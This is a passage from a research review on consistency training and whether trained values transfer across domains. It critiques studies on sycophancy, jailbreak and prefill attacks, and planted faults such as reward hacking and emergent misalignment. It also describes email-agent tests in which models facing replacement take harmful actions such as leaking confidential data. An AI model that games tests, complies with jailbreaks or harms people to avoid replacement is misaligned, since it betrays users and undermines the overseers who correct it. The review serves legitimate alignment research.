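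The experiment has no self-training control. Its other comparison models were trained on replies from older models, or on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so they don't show the effect of training the model on its own clean replies without the wrapped prompts. This gap is serious for sycophancy, because self-training removed more than a quarter of the bias from the trained cue in Chua and colleagues' experiment. For jailbreaks, a fall from 67.8 to 2.9 percent seems too large to be a side effect of generic fine-tuning. A general shift towards refusal could explain part of it, and a control trained to refuse the same harmful requests without the attacks would show how much.

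### A transfer matrix for one model

A transfer matrix shows how each kind of training affects other behaviours. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) built one for Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. They trained separate copies against sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustration, then tested each copy on all three problems and a fourth.

Frustration here means distress-like language after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers, and a judge model scores it from 0 to 10. The fourth problem is the prefill attack, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues in the same way. Its score is how much those words increase harmful compliance.

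| Training | Sycophancy ratio | ClearHarm score | Frustration | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy, on activations | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks, on outputs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration, on outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy ratio is the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before it. According to the table's heading, the ClearHarm column gives jailbreak success, so lower numbers should be better in every column.

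Gautam and colleagues emphasize that jailbreak training reduced the sycophancy ratio to 0.42 although it included no sycophancy prompts. But the same training left jailbreak success at 0.51, against 0.49 for the untrained model. Since the model didn't get better at resisting jailbreaks, the drop in sycophancy can't be a transfer of that resistance. Something else must have caused it, and the matrix doesn't show what. Jailbreak training also lowered frustration from 4.50 to 0.81, almost as far as training against frustration did, which again suggests a broad change in how the model replies.

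Output-level training can reduce jailbreaks more than Gautam and colleagues found. When Irpan and colleagues applied it to a Gemma 3 model of the same size, jailbreak success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4 to 11.0 percent. They trained on more examples and tuned the learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues used 164 filtered prompts for this model and trained a small set of added weights. The attacks in the two tests may also have differed. A developer who saw only Gautam and colleagues' result might have concluded that output-level training doesn't work against jailbreaks.

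The 0.87 in the ClearHarm column is harder to interpret because Gautam and colleagues describe it in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they treat it as jailbreak success, which would mean that frustration training made the model far more willing to help with harmful requests. They suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which suits a dissatisfied user but is wrong for a dangerous request. In the appendix, they report the same change, from 0.49 to 0.87, as an increase in the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would mean that frustration training made the model much safer.

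The paper's introduction agrees with the appendix, but the authors' online summary repeats the harmful reading. Until they correct one of them, this cell can't support a claim in either direction. The proposed explanation sounds reasonable, but the effect it explains may not have occurred.

Other entries also need checking. The 0.04 for sycophancy training matches the raw biased reasoning rate in the appendix, 0.039. The untrained model's rate was 0.267, so the ratio should be about 0.15, which is still a large improvement. The text treats the 0.42 for jailbreak training as a ratio, which may well be correct. If it were also a raw rate, sycophancy would have increased from 0.267 to 0.42, and the main example of positive transfer would disappear.

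The prefill baseline is also uncertain. The matrix gives 0.52 for the untrained model, but the appendix, which uses requests from a different dataset, gives 0.36 for this model and 0.52 for a Llama model. If 0.36 is closer to the right baseline, the three trained models barely differ from the untrained one.

### What the matrix lacks

Even if every number were confirmed, the matrix would cover only three training runs on one model. In their online summary, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they cherry-picked the strongest method for each problem. The sycophancy row uses a method that matches activations inside the model's feed-forward layers, while the other two rows use output-level training, so a difference between rows could come from the problem or from the method. The choice of output-level training for jailbreaks is also odd, because matching attention patterns had reduced jailbreak success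 on this model from 0.49 to 0.24.

The matrix has no row for fine-tuning without a consistency objective, but the appendix includes a partial substitute. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,868 ordinary instructions, as many examples as they used for frustration training. This raised the refusal rate on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.65. If the appendix correctly reports this as an increase, generic fine-tuning accounts for 16 of the 38 points gained by frustration training.

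On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the instruction-tuned model did better than the one with consistency training. It resisted the user's suggestion 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent after frustration training and 65.0 percent before any training. Part of this improvement came from learning the answer format. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the scoring program couldn't read 26 of its 200 replies before training and 3 afterward.

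On another sycophancy test, which asks about opinions, the model agreed with users 90.7 percent of the time before training and about 94 percent after every kind of frustration training. The instruction-tuned control reached 94.6 percent without any frustration data, so fine-tuning in general is a more likely cause of the increase than the frustration data, which Gautam and colleagues credit.

This control can't replace the missing row. It matches only the frustration experiment, and it isn't a self-training control because its examples come from a public dataset. The fall in sycophancy after jailbreak training has no control, although it is the result that most needs one.

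### New personas, positions and triggers

Gautam and colleagues also held out cues within a single problem. In one experiment, the prompt contained harmless-looking biographical facts about a notorious figure, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts with facts about Hitler and tested it on prompts about 43 other people and fictional characters. After output-level training, the model never adopted the identity of whoever the facts described, and it had a perfect score for its views in every case.

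The apparently complete transfer to new personas could reflect either a general resistance to personas or probe-matching. The personas were held out, but the evaluation asked only four questions, all among the 19 used in training, so the model could have scored perfectly by memorizing good answers to them.

In a related experiment, training appeared to help or harm depending on where the cue was placed, which a test of only one position would have missed. The researchers gave the frustration-trained model facts about five notorious people, either before or after the question. When the facts came first, it averaged 62.5 out of 100 for acceptable views, compared with 52.6 for the untrained model. When they came last, it averaged 48.0, compared with 77.8 for the untrained model. Instruction tuning lowered the 77.8 to 67.8, so it explains about a third of the gap between the two models.

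The strongest of these experiments began with models that behaved badly only when their instructions contained a particular description of the bad behaviour. Three such models, fine-tuned on reckless sports advice, gave misaligned replies 28.9 to 40.4 percent of the time with the description and almost never without it. The researchers then trained each model on fewer than 200 of its own replies from the safe condition, paired with the description, and misaligned replies fell to nearly zero.

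The improvement extended to paraphrases and indirect versions of the description, which produced misaligned replies at most 3 percent of the time. A similar amount of ordinary instruction tuning helped only partly, so further training alone does not explain the gain. A generic prompt asking for malicious behaviour still had some effect on models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

### From cues to values

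Cue-invariance training uses the model's own clean answer as its target, so it can spread a good behaviour to new conditions but can't create one. The developer in the running example could write two versions of the software agent's task. In one, the manager is cheerful and wants good news before Friday's announcement. In the other, the manager only asks for a status update. If the agent reports the broken backup only in the neutral version, cue-invariance training pushes it to report the backup in both. If the agent stays silent in both, its behaviour is already invariant, so the training won't correct it.

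Transfer to new cues is therefore evidence about whether a model keeps to a ranking under pressure, which is only one part of having a value. A model that ignores flattery, deadlines and repeated objections may still put comfort above candour whenever it writes a status update. This matters most in a held-out domain, where the developer doesn't know whether the model behaves well without pressure.

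Deciding what the model should ignore is also harder with values than with exam questions. A user's guess has no bearing on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a patient who says she has already discussed two medicines with her doctor has given the model a reason to shorten its warning. Training the model to discount such remarks would make it more consistent but worsen its judgment. The lower scores on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes suggest that this is a risk.

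The result on reworded questions is the most discouraging for value transfer. Training against hints did not improve agreement between answers to two wordings of the same question, even though both had the same correct answer. Agreement between answers about a patient's medicines and a homeowner's ceiling is a much larger step, because the model has to recognize that the two cases involve the same conflict even though the facts differ.

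Even so, Chua and colleagues showed that rewarding agreement can change behaviour well beyond the training prompts, and by more than self-training does. That makes value generalization more plausible than if all eight cues had failed. Because varied phrasing helped, the developer also has a reason to write the medical, financial and legal conflicts in many forms, so that no single template predicts when to disclose. Testing whether varied conflicts in three domains would produce disclosure in a fourth requires changing the subject matter, not just the cue, as Han and colleagues did in their work on safety warnings.

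## Experiments that hold out the subject domain or the value

Researchers use "generalization" for success on tests that contain new questions on a familiar subject, reworded training problems, an unfamiliar subject, a different type of task, or a conflict between values that training never covered. The table shows what a better score on each kind of test would mean for the developer who trains a model to disclose material risks in medicine, finance and law.

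| What is new | Example | Claim that a better score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Another patient mentions another dangerous pair of medicines | The model did more than memorize the training answers |
| Wording | The patient's question arrives as a terse note or a long email | The behaviour doesn't depend on one phrasing |
| Subject domain | A homeowner mentions a sagging ceiling | The behaviour extends to facts and vocabulary absent from training |
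| Type of task | A software agent finds that a backup can't be restored | The model discloses risks even when nobody has asked for advice |
| Value | The model has to weigh privacy against convenience in a clinic and in a shop | Training made the model more consistent in general, as well as more candid |

The rows run roughly from the easiest test to the hardest, but a developer can change each feature separately. For example, a building-repair test can reuse the wording of the medical scenarios, and an agent task can be about medicine. If the developer changes everything at once and the model fails, they can't tell which change was responsible. They learn more by changing the subject alone, then the type of task alone, and then both together.

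### Learning from the model's own replies

Han and colleagues call their method on-policy consistency training. "On-policy" means that the model learns from replies it writes during training instead of from a stored set. They start with two identical copies of a model. The teacher copy stays frozen and gets a prompt on which the model behaves well, while the student copy gets a prompt on which it behaves badly. The student writes a reply, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of that reply. For token number t, the training signal is

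δₜ = log P(token t | earlier tokens, student's prompt) − log P(token t | earlier tokens, teacher's prompt)

where the first probability comes from the student and the second from the teacher. Suppose a user asks how to cool an unventilated storage room with dry ice, and the student begins its reply with "Sure". If the student gave that word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher, whose prompt includes a warning about ventilation, gave it 0.06, then δ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Training makes tokens with a positive δ less likely and tokens with a negative δ more likely. The average of δ over the student's replies is the reverse KL divergence, which serves as the distance d in the general consistency objective.

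In the usual method, which Chua and colleagues used, the teacher writes replies in advance and the student is trained to reproduce them. The student therefore only learns to continue the teacher's openings, not to recover from its own bad ones. On-policy training corrects the student on the openings it produces itself. It takes more computation because every step needs new replies, and like the older method, it depends on a prompt that brings out the right behaviour.

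In both methods the student and the teacher answer the same request, so neither is value-consistency training, even when the test covers a new domain.

### New questions and new attacks

In a study of sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of prompts made from 4,998 exam questions. One prompt in each pair included a user's wrong suggestion. The test used 2,000 other questions from the same collection, which spans 57 subjects. The suggestions varied in wording, and both the training and test sets contained personal opinions and appeals to authority. The test therefore held out the questions and perhaps some of the wording, but none of the subjects.

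The untrained models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 11.2 percent after training on stored answers and 8.1 percent after on-policy training. The biased reasoning rate, which excludes mistakes the models would have made anyway, averaged 9.7, 5.5 and 2.4 percent, respectively. By that measure, on-policy training removed about three quarters of the effect of the user's suggestion.

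The models gave the same answer to both versions of a question in 83.0 percent of pairs before training and 88.8 percent after on-policy training. Since the suggestion had little effect after training, most of the remaining disagreements probably reflect general instability in the models' answers.

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Against a fixed set of attacks, both training methods worked almost perfectly. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model to find wordings that worked, which is a much harder test of new wording than a fixed list of paraphrases. The attacker practised on 15 of the test requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. It succeeded on 94 to 100 percent against the untrained models and on at most 1.2 percent against the models with on-policy training.

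On-policy training did better on average than training on stored answers, but the size of the advantage is less certain because the paper gives three different figures for stored answers. The attacker's average success rate against models trained on stored answers is 13 percent in the abstract, 5 percent in the main results and about 10 percent in the appendix table, all higher than the average for on-policy training.

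Training on stored answers appeared to match on-policy training on one model, gpt-oss-20b, where the attacker never succeeded against either version. But training on stored answers also lowered that model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, from 62.6 to 3.5 percent, far below what guessing would earn. The attacker may have failed because the model could barely answer questions at all. On-policy training left gpt-oss-20b at 57.6 percent, but it lowered Qwen3-8B from 57.1 to 37.9 percent.

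### Safety warnings in unseen domains

The third test used SAGE-Eval, a benchmark built around 104 safety facts, including one that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. Its prompts don't ask about safety. For example, in one prompt a user wants a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A model may know the fact and still supply the recipe, just as the model in the running example may know that two medicines interact and still give only packing advice.

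Han and colleagues put the relevant fact in the teacher's prompt and left it out of the student's. They used 54 facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity for training, and 50 facts about animals, children and outdoor activities for testing. In the test, the model therefore had to volunteer new warnings in domains left out of training. This is a much better test of value generalization than the sycophancy test.

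The scoring rewards reliability. For each fact, the researchers measured the share of prompts the model passed. They calculated the fraction of facts that reached each of nine thresholds, from 0 to 100 percent, and averaged the nine fractions. Because six of the thresholds are 84 percent or higher, a model that passed 90 percent of the prompts for every fact would score only 0.44. A model that always failed would score 0.11, since every fact reaches the threshold of zero.

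Han and colleagues report the result inconsistently. In the introduction and conclusion, they claim that on-policy training beat stored answers on all three model families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b). In the abstract and results section, they report that it beat stored answers on two and matched them on the third. The second version is more reliable because it describes the actual comparison, and the caption of the results chart also allows for a tie. They report the size of each gain only in that chart.

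A model passes if it warns the user, offers a safer alternative or refuses to answer, so refusing everything would earn a perfect score. The researchers therefore added harmless prompts on related topics, such as a question about suitable snacks for a 12-month-old. On these prompts, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b scored at least as well after on-policy training as before, while Llama's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it refused too often on a few facts.

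A model fails the harmless prompts only if it responds with a one-sentence refusal and nothing else. A model that attaches a needless warning to every answer still passes, and the same habit would help it on the dangerous prompts.

A self-training control and matched training settings would make the result easier to interpret. Han and colleagues compared on-policy training only with training on stored answers and with no training. For Qwen and gpt-oss, the on-policy runs used ten times the learning rate of the stored-answer runs, so part of the advantage may come from better settings. If the researchers chose those settings by looking at scores on animals, children and outdoor activities, those domains were not strictly held out.

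They did test the untrained model with the relevant fact in its prompt, as a reference point. Its score estimates how well the model could do if it always recalled the fact, which helps to separate a lack of skill from a failure of values.

Despite these problems, the experiment comes close to what the developer needs. But all seven domains belong to one benchmark, in which a user asks for everyday help and overlooks a known hazard. A model could learn to recognize everyday requests that contain a hazard, which would be probe-matching, and still fail to mention the broken backup.

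### When the developer has already used the domain

A domain may be missing from the labelled training data and still have influenced the model. Developers often have many prompts from the setting where they plan to use a model, even if nobody has marked which answers are good. Adapting the model with those prompts is sensible, but it changes what a later test in that domain can show.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the effect of such adaptation on two small models. In one task, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts and then had to summarize news articles. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the percentage of its summaries that a judge model preferred to ones written by a person.

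| Fine-tuning data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Reddit and news summaries | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| Summaries of news articles by a larger model | 95.7 | 83.4 |

Only the second row tests transfer to a held-out domain. Adding news summaries to the training data raised the score on news from 36.1 to 57.3, although the added summaries came without judgments about which were better. The 57.3 is a fair estimate of how well the adapted model summarizes news, but it doesn't measure whether training on Reddit posts carried over to news.

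Most of the even larger improvement in the last row seems to come from imitating a stronger writer, rather than from access to news articles. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote new summaries of the articles, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model trained only on news, but its score on Reddit posts also rose, from 59.6 to 95.7. Similarly, a developer who used a stronger model to write good disclosures for building repair could wrongly credit the consistency objective for an improvement that came from the stronger model.

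Karouzos and colleagues summarize transfer as the gap between a model's score in the training domain and its score in the new one. This gap can mislead, because a model that does badly in both domains also has a small gap. Direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, scored 89.9 percent on Reddit posts and 58.1 percent on news. Group relative policy optimization, which learns from the model's own replies, scored 62.6 and 58.8 percent. The first gap is more than eight times as large as the second, yet the two models did almost equally well on news. A test of whether a value transfers should compare each model's score in the new domain with the untrained model's score there.

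A new subject isn't necessarily a hard test, either. In their other task, the models learned from answers on a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from a cooking forum. Scores changed little between engineering and cooking, and the untrained Llama model even did better on cooking. The judge rewarded qualities such as clear and direct explanation, which applied equally to both subjects.

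The scores also did not show an odd kind of transfer. When asked whether the vegetables under a roast turkey add flavour, a model trained on the engineering forum answered that they hold the fat in the pan and prevent smoke and fires. Automated judges often rated answers in this style as helpful. Similarly, a model trained on medicine, finance and law might add lawyerly disclaimers to every reply about building repair. A judge that only checks whether a reply mentions the risk would count this as success.

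Uniform answers are another risk. The models that imitated the larger model's news summaries produced much less varied text. Across 16 sampled summaries of each article, their score for variation in meaning was about 0.06 or 0.07, compared with 0.30 for a model trained on ordinary summaries from both domains. This may do little harm in summaries, but researchers measuring value consistency could easily mistake a fixed template for a stable value.

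### Two values behind the same examples

Even when a model clearly succeeds in a held-out domain, it may be uncertain which value it learned. A model that discloses a drug interaction, a ruinous investment and a dangerous lease may have learned to put candour above comfort, or to protect the company from lawsuits. Either value would also lead it to warn about the homeowner's ceiling.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment for this problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents about a specification of its values and the reasons for them. They then fine-tune it on examples of the desired behaviour. Their method isn't consistency training, because it never rewards agreement between answers.

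In a toy version, the examples were conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

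The two copies developed different preferences in domains that the cheese data never mentioned. The first favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the values less strongly, so training on the preferences also contributed.

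This design rules out several explanations that other experiments can't. Both copies received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences, so its effects on response length, tone or caution can't explain why they differ. The difference comes from the documents. These may still have made the test easier, because an instruction to prefer affordable things in effect already covers art. The result shows that a model can apply a described value to new subjects, but value-consistency training also requires the model to infer the value from examples in several domains.

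The developer could borrow the idea by choosing test cases in which a model that values candour would act differently from one that values avoiding liability. The agent task is such a case if a written admission about the broken backup would expose the company to a lawsuit, because the first model would report the problem and the second would stay silent. If both models would give a warning, the test can't show which value a model has, however unfamiliar the subject.

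### From chat to agent tasks

Li and colleagues also tested transfer to a different type of task. They trained two Qwen models on conversations with one question and one answer, then tested them as email agents in a simulated company. While working, the agent discovers that the company may replace it and that it can prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking confidential data. The training conversations involved no tools or long tasks, and in the test the agent had to find the opportunity to cause harm for itself.

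Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68 percent of cases before training and 5 percent after training on the documents and conversations. Qwen3-32B went from 54 to 7 percent. The main comparison models, which trained on conversations with written reasoning but not on the documents, took harmful actions in 48 and 14 percent of cases, respectively. The documents were associated with a further drop of 43 points in Qwen2.5 but only 7 in Qwen3. With enough conversations, the comparison version of Qwen3 caught up and both versions approached zero, at which point the test was too easy to distinguish them.

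The tasks had a new format, but their theme was already in the specification, which covered self-preservation and agents that protect their own goals. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The conversations also demonstrated behaviour that followed this specification. The test then presented an agent with its own replacement. The experiment supports the claim that what a model learns from chat can affect how it acts as an agent, but it doesn't show that this extends to a conflict the documents never discussed.

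This closeness matters because training on text about AI systems can change how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which reports on adding documents about compassion after pretraining, suggests that timing may also matter, because these documents may have more effect when the model learns them last.

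The agent tests also started from models that had already learned to act as assistants, whereas the cheese experiment started from base models, as one of the researchers explained in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. A reader had suggested that a model with an established identity might treat the documents as instructions about how to appear. Agreement between the cheese and agent results doesn't show whether this happens, because a base model has no such identity.

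A clearer test of theme would apply the cheese design to agents. A developer would train one model on documents about self-preservation and another on equally long documents about an unrelated subject, and would train both on the same conversations. The developer could then test both models on tasks about being replaced and on others, such as one about a backup failure that would embarrass a manager. If the first model improved only on the replacement tasks, its training would have taught it about that situation rather than made it generally unwilling to do harm.

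Li and colleagues compared three specifications that contained the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data for each. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third divided the rules into many subrules and matched the explained version in length. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour.

They differed more in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. The Qwen2.5 result suggests that learning the reason for a rule helps in ways that covering more cases does not. But it rests on a qualitative reading of the models' reasoning, and the rates in Qwen3 were too low to show much difference.

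### A value absent from training

The most ambitious claim for value-consistency training is that rewarding a model for consistency about one value will make it consistent about others. A developer could test this by training a model on conflicts between candour and comfort, then presenting it with conflicts between privacy and convenience. A clinic receptionist's assistant might have to decide whether to share a patient's records to save time, and a shop's assistant might face the same choice about a customer's purchases.

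The right measure here is agreement between comparable cases. Neither a higher disclosure rate nor a general increase in privacy would matter if the model still protected patients' information but not shoppers'. The developer would also need a baseline for each conflict.

None of the experiments described here holds out the subject domain or the value. Gautam and colleagues came closest when they reported apparent transfer from jailbreaks to sycophancy, but those are faults in how a model handles prompts, not conflicts between values.

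The choice of the new value also affects how difficult the test is. A model trained to disclose risks may start admitting its own mistakes more often, but admitting mistakes is close to the value it was trained on. Privacy is a better choice because it sometimes requires the model to withhold information. Testing privacy can also reveal harm caused by the training. For example, a model that has learned to disclose every material risk might tell a client about a colleague's illness because the illness could delay a project.

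## Experiments on models given a known fault

If a developer trains an ordinary model for consistency and it then discloses more risks, nobody knows exactly what was wrong with it before. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. They call the faulty model a model organism, after the species biologists study as stand-ins for humans.

In the running example, the developer could fine-tune a model to reassure everyone, which would give it a high agreement score and a disclosure rate near zero. If consistency training raised only the agreement score, the developer would know the model had become more consistent without behaving better. An ordinary model starts with a mixture of good and bad replies, and both scores can rise together.

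### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani made 108 model organisms by training copies of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults each. For each fault, they trained five copies of each smaller model and one copy of each 70-billion-parameter model.

| Fault | Training that planted it | Test | Average rate after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a scoring rule) | Low-stakes examples, such as code that hard-codes the answers to its tests | 24 tasks that a model can game | 76.1% |
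| Emergent misalignment (narrow bad training that leads to broad bad behaviour) | Subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance always go with positive ratings | 4,279 reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the user is right and the model agrees | Similar problems in which the user is wrong | 77.6% |

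Each organism then answered new prompts. The researchers used a consistency method to turn the answers into training labels, fine-tuned the organism on those labels, and compared how often the fault appeared before and after fine-tuning.

Five of the methods differ in how they produce labels. Self-confidence draws three answers and keeps the one the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Diverse decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer when prompted to reason step by step or to reply in a structured format. Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft. Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5 and put the grade at the front. The other two methods are cue-invariance training on outputs and on activations.

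None of these methods rewards agreement on a value across domains. The researchers measured the faults and general abilities but not agreement, so the results don't show how much more consistent each model became.

### Results by fault

The paper reports 602 runs in total, but its tables add up to 682. The reported total appears to include 80 runs for the two cue-invariance methods together, while the tables list 80 for each. The table below separates the cue-invariance methods from the five label methods and gives the number of runs in which the fault became less common.

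| Fault | Five label methods | Two cue-invariance methods | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 72 of 135 | 39 of 40 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 77 of 120 | 38 of 40 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 66 of 133 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 34 of 134 | 9 of 40 | 25% |

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training generally suppresses reward hacking and emergent misalignment, amplifies sycophancy and has no systematic effect on spurious correlations. For reward hacking, this conclusion depends heavily on results from the cue-invariance methods. The label methods reduced reward hacking in only 53 percent of runs, although some reductions were large. Diverse decoding lowered the rate by an average of 27.7 points in the smaller models.

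The cue-invariance methods lowered reward hacking by about 50 points, but possibly by damaging the models. Models trained with these methods scored 26 to 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent, while models trained with the label methods scored about 52 percent. On GPQA, also a multiple-choice test, the cue-invariance models scored at most 5 percent, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for the label methods, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a model that can't answer exam questions probably can't reward hack either, so the drop in reward hacking is weak evidence of better behaviour.

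The text and the main chart also give different figures for diverse decoding and self-refinement. Each method reduced reward hacking in 74 percent of runs according to the text, and in 80 percent according to the chart. Both figures could be right if the first is 20 of 27 runs and the second is 20 of 25. The two extra runs would be those on the largest models.

Those models behaved differently. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2. For each fault, the ten runs came from five methods applied to the same two organisms, so their results are far from independent. Africa and Mani call the results exploratory and suggest that larger models game tests more coherently.

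They expect consistency training to weaken faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthen stable ones. As evidence, they compared labels produced by an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, which diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. But this comparison is between two models, and the theory is about how stable a fault is across one model's answers.

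### When picking the top answer strengthens a fault

Some consistency methods draw several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If the model draws k independent answers and the method keeps the top one, then

P(kept answer shows the fault) = E[ η(highest of the k scores) ]

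Drawing more answers tends to raise the highest score. Selecting the highest-scoring answer therefore increases the share of faulty answers if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and reduces it if they are less often faulty.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60 percent of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 20 percent of the low-scoring ones. A single random answer is then sycophantic 40 percent of the time. If the model draws three answers and the highest-scoring one is kept, that answer has a 7 in 8 chance of being a high-scoring one, so it is sycophantic 7/8 × 60 + 1/8 × 20 = 55 percent of the time. If the two rates are swapped, the result is 25 percent. If both rates are 40 percent, the result is 40 percent however many answers the model draws.

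The researchers estimated η by sorting answers into ten groups by score. Most of the curves were nearly flat, with less than 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. For diverse decoding and reward hacking in one 70-billion-parameter model, η ranged only from 47 to 56 percent. Choosing among answers like these can change the share of faulty labels by only a few percentage points, which is too little to explain the large changes after training.

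They also varied the number of answers. Reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 15 to 22 percent, depending on the method, even with one answer, when there is nothing to select. With 16 answers, it fell by only 7 to 10 percent. These are probably relative changes, because a companion table lists a fall of 39.0 from a starting rate of 22.78 percent, which would be impossible in percentage points.

The curve did slope for one model, the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, whose top-scoring answers showed less reward hacking than its lowest-scoring ones. The appendix calls this consistent with amplification, but the proposition implies that diverse decoding should then reduce reward hacking, and it did, by 36.7 points.

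Africa and Mani think the main cause is distributional shift, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual replies. In one test, they replaced half the labels with ones from another model. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter model doubled the relative fall in reward hacking, from 19.5 to 39.0 percent, while labels from a 70-billion-parameter model shrank it from 24.9 to 2.4 percent. The source of the labels clearly mattered, but the 19.5 and 24.9 percent figures should be the same, since no labels were replaced in either case. The difference between them gives a rough idea of the noise.

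### What self-training explains

In the self-training control, reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 points and became less common in 70 percent of runs, while emergent misalignment fell by an average of 0.8 points and became less common in 80 percent. Several consistency methods did no better than this control. Diverse decoding was clearly better on reward hacking, reducing it by 28.9 points more than the control in matching runs.

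The emergent misalignment result is relevant to held-out domains because the consistency labels concerned finance and the test questions were general. Training on finance changed behaviour in other subjects, but self-training had a similar effect, so most of the change can't be credited to consistency.

For sycophancy, the average change was −0.7 points with self-training, +6.0 with self-rewarding and +7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to scoring and selection. Selection seems an unlikely cause, because neither self-rewarding nor self-refinement chose among several answers in the main experiment, and the score curves for sycophancy were nearly flat. Asking a model to grade or improve its reply may itself encourage praise.

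The difference between self-refinement and self-training could also be due to chance. It was not statistically significant in matched comparisons, and among the label methods, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than self-training (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Besides the revision step, the two methods also differed in how they generated answers, since self-training used the most likely word at each step while self-refinement sampled its final answer at random.

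The starting model mattered more than the method. Averaged over the five label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Across all five smaller models, it rose by about 4 points on average. If these figures come from the same runs, the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of that increase.

This seems to conflict with the finding that sycophancy fell in only a quarter of runs, probably because a run with no change doesn't count as a fall, and a model that already agrees with every wrong answer can't become more sycophantic. So the evidence that consistency training can entrench sycophancy is strong for one base model but much weaker for models in general.

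The researchers also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. In the appendix, the researchers interpret a higher score as safer and conclude that consistency training restored safety. In the main text and the chart's caption, they correctly describe the score as a measure of harmful compliance, so the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. The starting score may be misleadingly low, since base models have not been trained to refuse and may have given useless replies. The self-training results cover only the four planted faults, so any fine-tuning might have caused the increase.

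### Good and bad clean answers

Irpan and colleagues found that both cue-invariance methods reduced sycophancy. In the planted models, however, sycophancy rose by 10.0 points after output-level training and by 18.8 points after activation-level training. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the quality of the models' answers to clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered clean prompts well, and filtered their data to keep prompts on which the model already behaved safely. They warn that without good answers to clean prompts, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.

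That fits a method that copies clean answers, but copying may not fully explain the rise in sycophancy. In the paper's example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with. A correct answer to that prompt should teach the model to correct a user who suggests 14. Damage to the models could also have caused the rise, especially because the judge had to label every reply, even an unusable one, as agreeing or correcting.

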